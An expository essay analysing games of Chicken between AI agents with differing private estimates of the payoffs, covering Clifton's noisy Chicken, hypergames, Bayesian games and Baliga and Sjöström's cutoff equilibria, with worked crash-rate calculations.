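# Games of Chicken between AI systems that estimate the payoffs differently

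## Chicken and private models of its payoffs

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player wants the other to give way, and both suffer badly if neither does. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, they crash. Biologists call the same game hawk–dove and use it to model two animals competing for a resource, while political scientists use it to model standoffs between states. Since about 2020, a few researchers have asked what would happen if the players were AI systems built by different developers. Such systems would have to estimate for themselves how bad a crash would be and how much winning is worth, and their estimates might well differ.

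### The game and its equilibria

The Chicken payoffs below come from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict involving AI. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 swerves | 0, 0 | -1, +1 |
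| Player 1 goes straight | +1, -1 | -10, -10 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. The best response to a player who swerves is to go straight, for +1 instead of 0, and the best response to a player who goes straight is to swerve, for -1 instead of -10. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Chicken has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes. In one, player 1 goes straight and player 2 swerves, and in the other the roles are reversed. Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium, because either player could get +1 instead of 0 by going straight.

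There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both players randomise. Suppose player 2 goes straight with probability q. Going straight then earns player 1 an average of (1 - q) × 1 + q × (-10), or 1 - 11q, while swerving earns (1 - q) × 0 + q × (-1), or -q. Player 1 does better by going straight if q is below 0.1 and by swerving if q is above 0.1. At exactly 0.1, both choices earn the same, so player 1 is willing to randomise. The game is symmetric, so player 2 is also indifferent if player 1 goes straight one time in ten. In this equilibrium, both players swerve in 81% of plays, one of them wins in 18%, and they crash in 1%. Each player averages -0.1, all of it from crashes, because a player's wins and defeats cancel out.

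With a crash that costs C instead of 10, the same calculation gives a probability of 1/C for going straight and 1/C² for a crash, so a crash ten times as costly would happen a hundred times less often. This is reassuring only if both players know C. Player 1 mixes at the rate that leaves player 2 indifferent, so player 1's probability depends on *player 2's* payoffs, not its own. Even the equilibrium that treats the players alike therefore requires each to know the other's payoffs. If player 1 wrongly thinks that a crash would cost player 2 only 5, player 1 will go straight 20% of the time, and a player 2 who knows this should swerve every time.

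### The quarrel over who yields

The payoffs add up to zero in three of the four cells. Only the crash destroys value, 20 units in total, and both players prefer any other outcome to it. They disagree about which other outcome is best, which makes Chicken a small bargaining problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls an outcome "conflict" if the players' interests partly diverge and some alternative would be better for one of them without being worse for another. The crash is the only such outcome in the table.

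In Chicken, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's best action depends on what they expect the other to do. Clifton separates two motives for refusing to cooperate: "greed", the gain from exploiting a cooperative partner, and "fear", the loss a player avoids by refusing when the partner refuses too. In the agenda's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma each is worth 1, so refusing is better whatever the other player does. In Chicken greed is worth 1 but fear is worth -9, so if the other player goes straight, going straight too is 9 worse than swerving. A player who expects the other to go straight should therefore swerve, which lets the other win.

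Traffic rules solve an easier problem than Chicken. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to make way for emergency vehicles by pulling over to different sides of the road. One copy learned to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, which the researchers took to be the Indian convention. Paired in simulation, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenarios, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Because the researchers built the clash into the training data, this result doesn't estimate how often independently built systems would clash. Either rule would have worked well for both models if both had followed it. In Chicken, each of the two pure-strategy equilibria favors one player, so the other player has a reason to hold out for the equilibrium they prefer.

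Fairness does not always single out one arrangement either. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, a 2020 post, Clifton considered an indefinitely repeated game of Chicken with unequal payoffs. If the players take turns yielding, player 1 averages 1.75 and player 2 averages 0.5. They could instead equalise their payoffs by playing one of the two outcomes twelve times for every seven of the other, or player 2 could demand still more because it can hurt player 1 more than player 1 can hurt it. Many such arrangements are equilibria of the repeated game, sustained by the threat of punishing any player who deviates. Two AI teams could each train agents to behave "fairly" among themselves but settle on different arrangements, with disastrous results when agents from the two teams met.

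Writers have used Chicken to describe conflicts between governments for much longer. Bertrand Russell likened nuclear brinkmanship to the drivers' contest, and Clifton recounts that the political scientists Snyder (1971) and Jervis (1978) used both Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma in their work on international conflict. Later work on war added richer models of negotiation, in which each state has private knowledge of its own strength and costs.

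### Three ways for models to differ

So far both players have had the same payoff table. AI systems would more likely have what Clifton (2021), in *Collaborative game specification*, calls private models, where each agent has its own estimate of the game, which the other agent does not see. The estimate may be explicit, as in a system that plans with a learned model of the world, or implicit in a neural network's behaviour, in which case someone would have to extract it. Two private models can differ for different reasons, and a remedy for one cause may not work for another.

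In the simplest case, the agents' estimates differ because of noise. Suppose a crash has a true payoff of −10 for each car, but one agent estimates it at −8 and the other at −12. Clifton points out that this can happen even when both agents have the same dataset, because they may use different methods of estimation. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein similarly names differences in how people and machines analyse information as one likely source of conflict between them. Because there is a true payoff to estimate, two honest agents who compared their estimates would usually get closer to it than either would alone. Clifton's 2021 game, Noisy Chicken, is an example of this case, since each agent sees the true payoffs with its own random error.

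An example that Clifton takes from the political scientist Robert Powell shows why a shared estimate is valuable. Two countries dispute a territory of value d, and a war would cost each of them c. If both trust a simulator that gives the first country a probability p of winning, they can award the territory by a lottery with those odds, and each saves c. Now suppose they trust different simulators, and the first country rates its chances at 70% while the second rates its own at 60%. Their claims add up to 130% of the territory. A lottery can still satisfy both, but only if their combined costs of war are at least 30% of the territory's value. If the costs are lower, at least one country would rather fight, even though both have been honest and have reasoned soundly from their own estimates.

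A driver may also know something about its own payoffs that its rival doesn't. For example, only a car's owner might know that it has a reinforced front, so that a crash would reduce its driver's payoff by 0.5 instead of 10. The other driver lacks this fact, and averaging estimates can't make up for that. Asking the owner isn't a reliable way to find out, because every driver wants rivals to believe its car has a reinforced front. The political scientist James Fearon gave three main explanations of why rational states go to war: private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it, the inability to make binding promises, and stakes that the parties cannot divide. Clifton thinks the last explanation is the weakest, because a lottery can allocate an indivisible prize.

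Agents may also have different games in mind. One agent's model might include a third action, such as turning off down a side road, where the other's has only two. P. G. Bennett introduced the term "hypergame" for this in the 1970s. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) defines a hypergame as a collection of perceived games, one for each player, each with its own list of players, actions and preferences. In a first-level hypergame, no player realises that the views differ. In a second-level hypergame, at least one player does, and reasons about the game that the other seems to be playing. Bennett's best-known case was the fall of France in 1940, where the French command had not considered a main German attack through the Ardennes. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025) uses the same case as an example of players who must reason about how the others see a conflict.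 Chaib-draa's *Hypergame Analysis in Multiagent Environments* (2001) applied the idea to software agents and examined how a third party might help agents that misperceive each other's games.

Agents can misperceive the payoffs and still avoid a crash. Trencsenyi and colleagues describe an equilibrium for hypergames as a combination of actions that is a Nash equilibrium in every player's perceived game. For the two agents who put the loss from a crash at 8 and at 12, "Player 1 goes straight, player 2 swerves" is an equilibrium in both models. If they settle on it, they can play it for years without finding out that their figures differ. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) makes the general point that when each player does what the others expect, no one has a reason to revise a mistaken view. But in Chicken the reverse arrangement is also an equilibrium in both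 models, and if each agent picks the equilibrium in which it wins, both go straight and crash.

Hypergame analysis usually ranks outcomes instead of assigning them numerical payoffs. This helps when nobody can put a credible number on a disaster. But estimating how often agents will crash requires probabilities, so rankings alone could not have produced the 1% crash rate derived above.

### Bayesian games and the common prior

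In a Bayesian game, each player has a *type*, which represents what only that player knows, such as its private model of the payoffs. All players start from a common prior, a single probability distribution over the possible types, and each then learns its own type. A player's strategy assigns an action, or a random choice among actions, to each of its possible types. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player gets the highest expected payoff it can, given the prior and the other players' strategies.

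In a small example with the reinforced car, player 1 has the payoffs in the table, and both players know it. Player 2 is either ordinary, with the payoffs in the table, or reinforced, with a crash payoff of -0.5. A reinforced player 2 always goes straight, because even a crash is better than the -1 for swerving when player 1 goes straight. Suppose the common prior probability that player 2 is reinforced is 20%. Player 1 then faces at least a 20% chance that player 2 will go straight. Swerving is better for player 1 whenever that chance is above 10%, so player 1 swerves. An ordinary player 2 can work this out, so it also goes straight and gets +1, even though its car is not reinforced. This is the only equilibrium, and the players never crash.

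At a prior of 5%, the game has three equilibria. In the first, player 1 still swerves and both types of player 2 go straight. In the second, player 1 goes straight, the ordinary type swerves and the reinforced type goes straight. Player 1 then averages 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (-10) = 0.45, compared with -0.05 from swerving, and 5% of plays end in a crash. The third equilibrium involves random choices and has a crash rate of 1%. Crashes can therefore happen even when both players reason correctly and agree on all the odds.

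Crashes can also happen because the players disagree on the odds. Suppose player 1 puts the chance of a reinforced car at 5%, while player 2 assumes that both of them put it at 20%. If player 2's car is not reinforced, player 2 will still go straight, confident that player 1 will swerve, but player 1 may go straight too. Clifton calls the task of getting agents to start from compatible odds the prior selection problem.

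The formalism can also handle noise if an agent's type is the estimate it has formed. Hypergames fit less easily, because an agent whose model omits the side road can hardly assign it a probability. A commenter on Clifton's 2020 post noted that the usual method gives every agent beliefs over one common set of possible worlds, which someone must fix in advance.

### Agents and their principals

An AI agent plays Chicken on behalf of a "principal", Hammond and colleagues' term for the person, group or other entity for whom an agent acts. Here the principal is the developer or owner who chooses the agent's policy and receives its payoffs. There are therefore two separate games. In the first, the principals choose what sort of agent to send, and in the second, the agents choose whether to swerve or go straight.

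Clifton's 2020 post, *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, is about the principals' game, in which the principals each deploy a learning algorithm at the same time and the algorithms act from then on. Clifton assumed that every agent pursues exactly what its principal values, so any remaining failure would be one of coordination rather than alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend). Many such failures are still possible. stefan.torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, likewise argued that aligning each system with its own developers does not sufficiently address the risk of catastrophic bargaining failure between systems.

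There are several reasons to expect principals to field agents with different models. Developers build and test their systems separately, and they hold private information about their own payoffs and technical capabilities. An agent's "beliefs" may be a complicated property of a neural network that nobody chose directly, and it is especially hard to learn what another agent privately knows by watching it. Clifton thinks, in the post, that many priors may be reasonable for such an agent, so careful developers could end up with different ones. However, many AI products derive from a few underlying models, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems with a common origin may find it easier to reason about one another. A common origin should reduce differences in method, but it would not show either agent what the other's principal stands to lose.

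Some readers of the 2020 post doubted that this was a separate problem. One argued that it arises only when agents do not know who their partner is, and that principals who can agree on priors could just as well agree to deploy a single agent. Another replied that developers may be able to settle far fewer issues in advance than their agents will eventually face, and that an agent can know a lot about its partner and still fail to coordinate. The reply seems right for Chicken, where two players who know all the payoffs can still crash.

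The post dealt mainly with priors, but Clifton noted in a footnote that the problem was more general, since agents might model their interaction "using different games entirely". The March 2021 paper took up that wider problem. In it, Clifton assumed that the agents have too little computing power to reason about every model their counterpart might hold, but that their developers can simulate many encounters before deployment and use the results to choose policies. Without such preparation, each agent in the paper's example treats its own estimate as the true game, picks an equilibrium of that game, and plays its own strategy from that equilibrium.

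## When each agent trusts its own estimate

An agent's default policy is what it does when it acts on its private model without consulting the other agent. Clifton used noisy Chicken to show that a sensible-looking default policy can be dangerous. In his example, both agents aim for the best total outcome and apply the same rule, but they crash in a quarter of plays, even though their models may differ only slightly.

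### Noisy Chicken step by step

The running example needs random error in only one payoff, the one player 1 gets from going straight while player 2 swerves. Its true value is +1, but agent 1 estimates it at 1 + e1 and agent 2 at 1 + e2. The two errors are independent, and each is as likely to be positive as negative. Both agents estimate every other payoff correctly.

Each agent then finds the Nash equilibria of the table it sees, picks the one with the highest total payoff, and plays its own part in it. Mutual swerving has a total of 0 but is not an equilibrium, and the mixed equilibrium has a total of about -0.2, so the choice is between the two pure equilibria. In each agent's model, the payoffs add up to 0 if player 2 wins and to the agent's own error if player 1 wins. An agent therefore concludes that player 1 should win if its error is positive, and that player 2 should win if its error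 is negative.

Suppose that agent 1's error is +0.3 and agent 2's is -0.2. Agent 1 thinks that a win for player 1 would produce a total of 0.3, which beats 0, so it goes straight. Agent 2 thinks the same outcome would produce a total of -0.2, which is worse than 0, so it goes straight too. There are four combinations of errors, each with a probability of 1/4:

| | Agent 2's error is positive: it swerves | Agent 2's error is negative: it goes straight |
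| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1's error is positive: it goes straight | Player 1 wins | Crash |
| Agent 1's error is negative: it swerves | Both swerve | Player 2 wins |

A player's wins and losses cancel out and mutual swerving has a payoff of 0, so each player averages a quarter of the crash payoff of -10, which is -2.5, compared with -0.1 in the mixed equilibrium. The agents crash when each has made an error in its own favour, and neither can detect this from its own payoff table. Clifton ran 1,000 simulated plays, with errors of standard deviation 0.5, to compare the default policies with a procedure for combining the two models. About 250 of those plays should end in a crash under the default policies.

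How a 25% crash rate is spread across pairs of agents depends on where the errors come from. If the agents estimate the payoffs afresh each time, every pair will crash in about a quarter of its encounters. But if the errors come from fixed differences in method, they will recur, so a quarter of pairs will crash every time they meet, until someone changes a model, and the other pairs will never crash. A developer who tested an agent against only one partner could easily miss the problem.

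### Players who don't know they are wrong

*Noisy Games* (Varsos, Flouris and Bitsaki, 2023) studies a broader class of games in which each player has a wrong payoff table and doesn't suspect it. In the paper's example, two robots play the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to choose the same action but each prefers a different one. A controller sends them the payoff table through a damaged communication module, which adds a normally distributed error to every number. Each robot chooses a strategy that belongs to some Nash equilibrium of the table it received, but the true table determines its payoff. The paper calls the resulting pair of strategies a natural misinformed equilibrium and derives the probability that the players will behave much as they would have without noise.

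Their definition doesn't require the two players to have the same equilibrium in mind. Swerving and going straight each belong to some equilibrium of Chicken, so a crash counts as a natural misinformed equilibrium even if both payoff tables are accurate. Clifton's agents also follow a rule that picks one equilibrium. If one of the two pure equilibria had a higher total payoff and the agents saw the payoffs exactly, both would pick it and never crash. The rule therefore makes it possible to attribute crashes to estimation errors alone.

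Varsos and colleagues also explain how these players differ from those in a Bayesian game. A designer who expected errors would build an agent to treat every payoff it received as uncertain and adjust its strategy accordingly. An agent whose designer did not expect errors takes no such precautions. Clifton's agents also take none, but because their computing power is limited.

### Real advantages, shared errors and bias

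In Clifton's example, the two pure equilibria are tied. The calculations below extend his model and are not from his paper. They assume normally distributed errors with standard deviation s.

Suppose winning is really worth 1 + m to player 1, so the players' total payoff is m higher when player 1 wins than when player 2 does. An agent recognises this advantage if m plus its error is positive, which has probability F(m/s), where F is the standard normal distribution function. The agents crash if agent 1 recognises the advantage and agent 2 misses it, so the crash rate is F(m/s) × F(-m/s). Both agents swerve if agent 1 misses the advantage and agent 2 recognises it, which has the same probability.

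| Player 1's true advantage | Player 1 wins | Player 2 wins | Both swerve | Crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| m = s | 71% | 3% | 13% | 13% |
| m = 2s | 95% | under 1% | 2% | 2% |

If the errors have Clifton's standard deviation of 0.5, player 1 in the middle row values winning at 1.5 instead of 1. Even with that advantage, the agents crash in about one play in eight. The crash rate doesn't fall to the mixed equilibrium's 1% until the advantage reaches about 2.3 standard deviations.

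The errors may also be correlated, for example because the agents learned from the same data or descend from the same underlying model. If the correlation is r and there is no true advantage, the crash rate is 1/4 - arcsin(r)/(2π), which is 17% at a correlation of 0.5 and 7% at 0.9. A 1% crash rate would require a correlation of about 0.998. Correlation reduces crashes without making either agent more accurate, because avoiding a crash under this rule depends more on the agents making the same error than on the error being small. If both agents badly overrate player 1's prize, they will agree that player 1 should win, and player 1 will win.

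Each agent might tend to err in its own favour, which would make crashes more likely than independent errors alone. An overview of research at the Center on Long-Term Risk says that conflict can arise when agents that are uncertain about each other's resolve overestimate their own by comparison. Suppose each agent's estimate leans towards its own side by an average of b. At a tie, the crash rate is then F(b/s) squared, which is 48% if the bias is half the standard deviation and 71% if the two are equal. If each agent instead leaned towards the other's side by one standard deviation, they would crash in only 3% of plays and both swerve in 71%. In the running example, mutual swerving is no worse overall than the other peaceful outcomes, so agents with this bias would do far better than unbiased ones.

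### Why small errors don't help at a tie

The standard deviation s has no effect on the crash rate when m is 0. Agents that estimate the prize to within 0.0005 crash as often as agents that estimate it to within 0.5, because the rule depends only on whether the error is positive or negative. Better estimates reduce crashes when one side has a real advantage. If the advantage equals s, halving s cuts the crash rate from 13% to 2%.

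How much the tie matters therefore depends on how often agents meet in situations close to one. Suppose the true advantage varies between encounters, following a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation t. The two agents' estimates then have a correlation of t²/(t² + s²), and the formula for correlated errors gives the average crash rate. The agents crash in 17% of encounters if true advantages are typically as large as the errors, 7% if they are three times as large, and 2% if they are ten times as large. Once the errors are small, halving them roughly halves the number of crashes. The crash rate would fall to the mixed equilibrium's 1% only if the errors were less than a twentieth of the typical advantage. Clifton's 25% is the rate for a tie, the hardest case, so it overstates the average for a mixed set of encounters, although that average can still be high.

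The online essay *Buridan's ass in coordination games* contains a proof that bears on whether a cleverer rule could avoid the trouble at the tie. Its title refers to the donkey of philosophical legend that starves between two equally good piles of hay. In the essay's game, two players with identical interests each choose X or Y. Each gets 1 if both choose X, u if both choose Y, and nothing if their choices differ, where u is between 0 and 2. Each player sees u with a small independent error. The obvious rule is to choose Y if one's own reading of u is above 1, but when u is very close to 1, one player may read it as slightly above 1 and the other as slightly below, so their choices differ.

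The essay shows that no pair of rules can avoid this for every value of u if the players choose independently after seeing their readings. Because of the noise, a player's probability of choosing Y changes continuously as u rises. A sensible player will seldom choose Y when u is 0 and will usually choose it when u is 2, so at some value in between the probability must be exactly one half. At that value the other player has only an even chance of matching, whatever it does. Rules that never give a probability of one half do badly at one of the extremes instead. For any pair of rules, there is some u at which the players get at least 0.5 less than they would with perfect coordination.

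The same reasoning carries over to Chicken. Suppose player 1 usually goes straight when it has a large advantage and usually swerves when player 2 has one. At some point in between, player 1 goes straight exactly half the time. If the players choose independently, there is a 50% chance at that point that both swerve or both go straight. Clifton's default policies divide this 50% equally between mutual swerving and crashes, but other policies could divide it differently. If player 2 always swerved near the tie, every failure there would be mutual swerving. Players who respond to the advantage in this way will therefore sometimes fail to coordinate, but they need not crash 25% of the time.

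The essay also notes a limit to its result: players who share a prior over u can agree on a pair of rules that does well on average, and their average loss will be small if near-ties are rare. The guarantee for every possible u matters most when an adversary can choose the situation, or when the players cannot model their environment well enough to know how often they will face a tie.

### A worse crash does not make these agents more careful

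The default policy compares the total payoff if player 1 wins with the total if player 2 wins. Neither total includes the crash payoff, so once a crash is bad enough that swerving is the best response to a player who goes straight, making it worse doesn't change what the agents do. With a crash cost of C, each agent's average payoff is -C/4. In the mixed equilibrium, however, players swerve more often as C rises.

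| Cost of a crash to each player | Crash rate, default policies | Average payoff, default policies | Crash rate, mixed equilibrium | Average payoff, mixed equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 25% | -2.5 | 1% | -0.1 |
| 100 | 25% | -25 | 0.01% | -0.01 |
| 1,000 | 25% | -250 | 0.0001% | -0.001 |

When a crash means a loss of 10, the default policies lose 25 times as much as the mixed equilibrium. When it means a loss of 1,000, they lose 250,000 times as much. The agents know exactly how large the loss from a crash would be, but their decision rule doesn't take it into account. People often hope that the scale of a possible disaster will keep both sides careful, which depends on decision rules that respond to that scale.

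Some disagreements are therefore harmless. Two agents that estimate the loss from a crash at 8 and at 12 will act as they would if both estimated it at 10. But a difference of a hundredth of a unit in their estimates of the value of winning can make them crash. A developer could not reduce crashes by improving the agents' estimates of how bad a crash would be.

### Other ways of choosing an equilibrium

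Clifton chose the equilibrium with the highest total payoff "for the purposes of illustration", and the result may depend on that choice. According to *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015), a common way to choose among the three equilibria of Chicken is to look for an evolutionarily stable strategy, which no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone in a population follows it. Only the mixed equilibrium of Chicken meets this condition.

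Noise in the estimates would have little effect on agents that played the mixed equilibrium of their own private models. An agent that puts the cost of a crash at 8 for both players goes straight one time in eight, and an agent that puts it at 12 goes straight one time in twelve. They crash in one play out of 96, or 1.04%, compared with 1% if both had the correct figure of 10. An error in player 1's prize also does little harm. If agent 2 overestimates the prize by 0.5, it goes straight 14% of the time instead of 10%, and the crash rate rises to 1.4%. A small error changes these agents' probabilities slightly, but under the default policy it can reverse an agent's action.

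Making the rule account for losses from a crash would not be enough by itself to prevent crashes. A standard criterion called risk dominance compares how much the players would lose by departing from each equilibrium. If both value winning equally, it favours the equilibrium in which the player with less to lose from a crash goes straight. But if both players would actually lose the same amount in a crash, and each agent estimates the two losses with independent noise, each agent is again equally likely to pick either equilibrium, so the crash rate is still 25%, however large the losses are.

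A fixed convention, such as letting the older system go straight, would be almost unaffected by noise, because both pure equilibria exist in both agents' models unless an error is large enough to make winning look worthless. However, the newer system's developer would have to accept that its agent always loses. Noisy Chicken avoids this disagreement by giving both agents the same rule from the start. Without a shared rule, agents can crash even if neither has made an estimation error, as when they follow the rival ideas of fairness in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*.

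The crash rate also depends on the size and placement of the errors. Very small errors in all eight payoffs would again give a crash rate of about 25%, because the agents would still be comparing two nearly equal totals. Larger errors could lower the crash rate by making mutual swerving look so attractive that an agent preferred the mixed equilibrium, in which it would usually swerve.

### Would developers field such agents?

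The default policy is a poor response to itself. An agent that follows it goes straight 50% of the time, and swerving is the better choice against any opponent that goes straight more than 10% of the time. Against a default-policy agent, always swerving averages -0.5, while following the default policy averages -2.5. Following one's own estimate is the better choice only if the correlation between the agents' errors is above about 0.95. Only then does the chance that the other agent also goes straight, given that one's own estimate favours going straight, fall below 10%.

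A developer who ran the simulations that Clifton has in mind would quickly see, without much computing power, how badly two default-policy agents do together. So a lack of computing power during play is a weak reason to expect such agents from a developer who has tested them against realistic partners. It is a stronger reason if the developer tested the agent only against copies with the same private model, because those copies always agree and never crash.

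Suppose, though, that both principals run the simulations and each chooses between the default policy and always swerving. If both choose the default policy, each averages -2.5. If both choose always swerving, each gets 0. If they choose differently, the principal who chose the default policy averages +0.5 and the other averages -0.5. The principals are therefore playing another game of Chicken, in which choosing the default policy is equivalent to going straight. Each wants the other to choose always swerving, and simulation alone doesn't determine which of them will.

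More capable agents could reason about each other during play instead of relying on their developers' tests. But this might not make their models agree, because according to the overview from the Center on Long-Term Risk, the data may fit many different models of another agent, especially when that agent has an incentive to hide what it knows. Still, an agent can recognize that the other's estimate may differ from its own without knowing what that estimate is. It could use a cutoff strategy, going straight only when its private gain from doing so exceeds a fixed value and swerving otherwise. To set that value well, it would have to judge how often the other agent will go straight.

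## When each agent allows for the other's uncertainty

Each agent's best cutoff depends on the cutoff the other uses. In *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, Baliga and Sjöström (2009) solved for both cutoffs in a family of conflict games that includes Chicken. Their examples involve countries, such as two deciding whether to send soldiers into a disputed territory, but the model fits any two players who know their own stakes better than their rival's.

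### The cutoff condition

Each player in the model has a private number h, which Baliga and Sjöström call its hostility. For an AI agent, h can stand for its best estimate of what its principal gains by going straight. Two further numbers are the same for both players, and both know them: c is the cost of a crash to a player who went straight, and d is the cost of swerving while the other goes straight. A player's own payoffs are then:

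| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The player swerves | 0 | -d |
| The player goes straight | h | h - c |

This is the running example when h = 1, c = 11 and d = 1. Changing h changes both payoffs in the bottom row, so an agent with h = 1.5 gets 1.5 from winning and -9.5 from a crash.

Suppose an agent thinks the other will go straight with probability p. It expects h - pc from going straight and -pd from swerving, so going straight is better by h - (c - d)p, or h - 10p in the running example. If h is below 0, the difference is negative for every p, and the agent always swerves. If h is above 10, the difference is positive for every p, and the agent always goes straight, because even a crash is better for it than swerving. The driver of the reinforced car was an agent of this kind. Agents with an h between 0 and 10 are "opportunists", which want to do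 the opposite of what the other does.

An agent should therefore go straight exactly when h is above a cutoff of 10p. If both agents use the same cutoff x and draw h independently from the same distribution, p is the probability that h exceeds x. The equilibrium condition is then x = (c - d)(1 - F(x)), where F(x) is the probability that h is at most x. An agent whose h equals the cutoff is indifferent between the two actions, and any other agent strictly prefers the action it takes.

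### Narrow and wide uncertainty

In the running example, suppose first that h is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The condition becomes x = 10(1.5 - x), which gives a cutoff of about 1.36. Each agent goes straight with probability 0.136, and they crash in 1.9% of plays. Clifton's default policies produced crashes in 25% of plays, so the agents gain a lot by allowing for each other's uncertainty. Each agent's average payoff is about -0.13 per play, close to the -0.1 of the mixed equilibrium.

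Now suppose that h lies anywhere between -5 and 7. The average is still 1, but each agent knows far less about its rival. The cutoff rises to about 3.18, each agent goes straight with probability 0.318, and they crash in 10% of plays. An agent would prefer a crash to yielding only if its h were above 10, so in every crash both agents took a risk and would have done better by yielding.

| Range of h | Crash payoff when h = 1 | Cutoff | Chance of going straight | Crash rate | Other equilibria? |
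| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 to 1.05 | -10 | 1.04 | 10.4% | 1.1% | Yes |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | -10 | 1.36 | 13.6% | 1.9% | Yes |
| -5 to 7 | -10 | 3.18 | 31.8% | 10% | No |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | -100 | 1.49 | 1.5% | 0.02% | Yes |
| -5 to 7 | -100 | 6.25 | 6.3% | 0.4% | Yes |

Agents that use cutoffs respond to how bad a crash would be, unlike the default policies. In the narrow range, making a crash about ten times as bad cuts the crash rate from 1.9% to about 0.02%. Making crashes worse reduces the crash rate whenever both agents work from this condition and know how bad a crash would be, but in some other models, more damaging conflict makes players bolder.

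The last column of the table shows that the agents have two more equilibria when h is between 0.5 and 1.5. In one, player 1 always goes straight and player 2 always swerves. Player 2 can't do better, because going straight would earn it at most 1.5 - 11 = -9.5, and player 1 can't do better, because it wins every time. The other equilibrium reverses the roles. In both, the agents never crash and their average total payoff is 0, compared with about -0.25 when they share a cutoff. But reasoning correctly about the other agent's uncertainty still doesn't settle which agent yields.

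The shared cutoff in the narrow range is also fragile, because a modest error about how often the rival goes straight can switch an agent from always swerving to always going straight, or the reverse. An agent that expects its rival to go straight more than 15% of the time will always swerve, and one that expects less than 5% will always go straight. Its behaviour depends on the cutoff only while its estimate stays between those figures.

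### Why wide uncertainty leaves one equilibrium

With h between -5 and 7, each agent can work out what the other will do without assuming any convention. An agent with a negative h always swerves, and 5/12 of the range is negative, so neither agent will go straight more than 58% of the time. Any agent with an h above 5.8 should therefore go straight, so each agent goes straight at least 10% of the time. Given that minimum, an agent with an h below 0.97 should swerve, which lowers the maximum to 50%. The next two steps raise the minimum to 16% and lower the maximum to 45%. With further steps, the two bounds converge at 31.8%.

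Baliga and Sjöström describe this as a spiral. Agents with little to gain back down for fear of meeting a bold rival, which makes agents with more to gain bolder, which makes still more agents back down. The spiral needs a starting point, which here is the agents that always swerve. Between 0.5 and 1.5, no agent always swerves or always goes straight, so the first step rules nothing out.

There can be only one equilibrium in cutoffs if the density of h is everywhere below 1/(c - d). For a uniform distribution, the density is 1 divided by the width of the range, so this holds when the range is wider than c - d. Suppose player 2 raises its cutoff by a small amount. Its chance of going straight falls by that amount times the density, so player 1's best cutoff falls by that amount times the density times (c - d). When the density is below 1/(c - d), this response is smaller than the change that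 caused it, and the same is true with the players swapped. If there were two equilibria, player 1's cutoffs in them would have to be closer together than player 2's, and player 2's closer together than player 1's, which is impossible.

In the running example, 1/(c - d) is 0.1. The density is 1 in the narrow range, ten times that limit, and 1/12, or about 0.083, in the wide range, which is below it. Baliga and Sjöström also prove that under this condition, with independent h, every equilibrium must use cutoffs. The condition is sufficient for a single equilibrium but not necessary. For example, if every possible h were negative, there would be only one equilibrium even if the range were too narrow to meet the condition.

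A worse crash makes this condition harder to meet. With a crash payoff of -100, the density would have to be below 0.01, and even the range from -5 to 7 is too narrow. Equilibria then reappear in which one agent goes straight whenever its h is positive and the other always swerves. If both agents expected to be the one that goes straight, they would crash in 34% of plays. So a worse crash payoff makes agents that share a cutoff much safer, but it also makes it uncertain again which equilibrium they are in.

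### Where the mixed equilibrium comes from

Mixed equilibria have long bothered game theorists, because a player who is indifferent between two actions has no reason to choose them in exactly the right proportions. In 1973, John Harsanyi answered that nobody has to randomise. Each player's payoffs vary a little in ways that the others can't see, and each player does what is best given its own payoffs, so its choice looks random to anyone who doesn't know them.

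Game Theory 101's *The Purification Theorem* states the result using cutoffs. Adding a small, private disturbance to a payoff creates a game with an equilibrium in which each player uses a cutoff. As the disturbance shrinks to zero, the chance of each action approaches its probability in the original game's mixed equilibrium. This works for almost all mixed equilibria.

In the running example, if h is uniform with average 1 over a range of width w, an agent that uses the same cutoff as its rival goes straight with probability (1 + w/2)/(10 + w). This is 13.6% at a width of 1 and 10.4% at a width of 0.1. As the width approaches zero, the probability approaches 10% and the crash rate approaches 1%. Two deterministic agents that each know something small about their own stakes can therefore produce the same 1% crash rate as agents that toss weighted coins.

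As the range becomes very wide, the formula approaches one half and the crash rate approaches 25%. This matches the figure for the default policies only by coincidence. When the range is very wide, nearly every agent prefers the same move whatever its rival does, and many of those that crash would rather crash than yield.

Purification doesn't favour the mixed equilibrium over the two pure ones. For small disturbances, the equilibria in which one agent always yields also survive.

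### Noisy readings of the same payoffs

Baliga and Sjöström's players know their own payoffs exactly, so noisy Chicken is closer to the "global games" that van Damme and Carlsson studied in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). In a global game, chance draws the payoffs from a given class of games, and each player observes them with some noise. They proved that in games with two players and two actions, as the noise vanishes, players who repeatedly discard strategies that can't be best must end up in the risk-dominant equilibrium.

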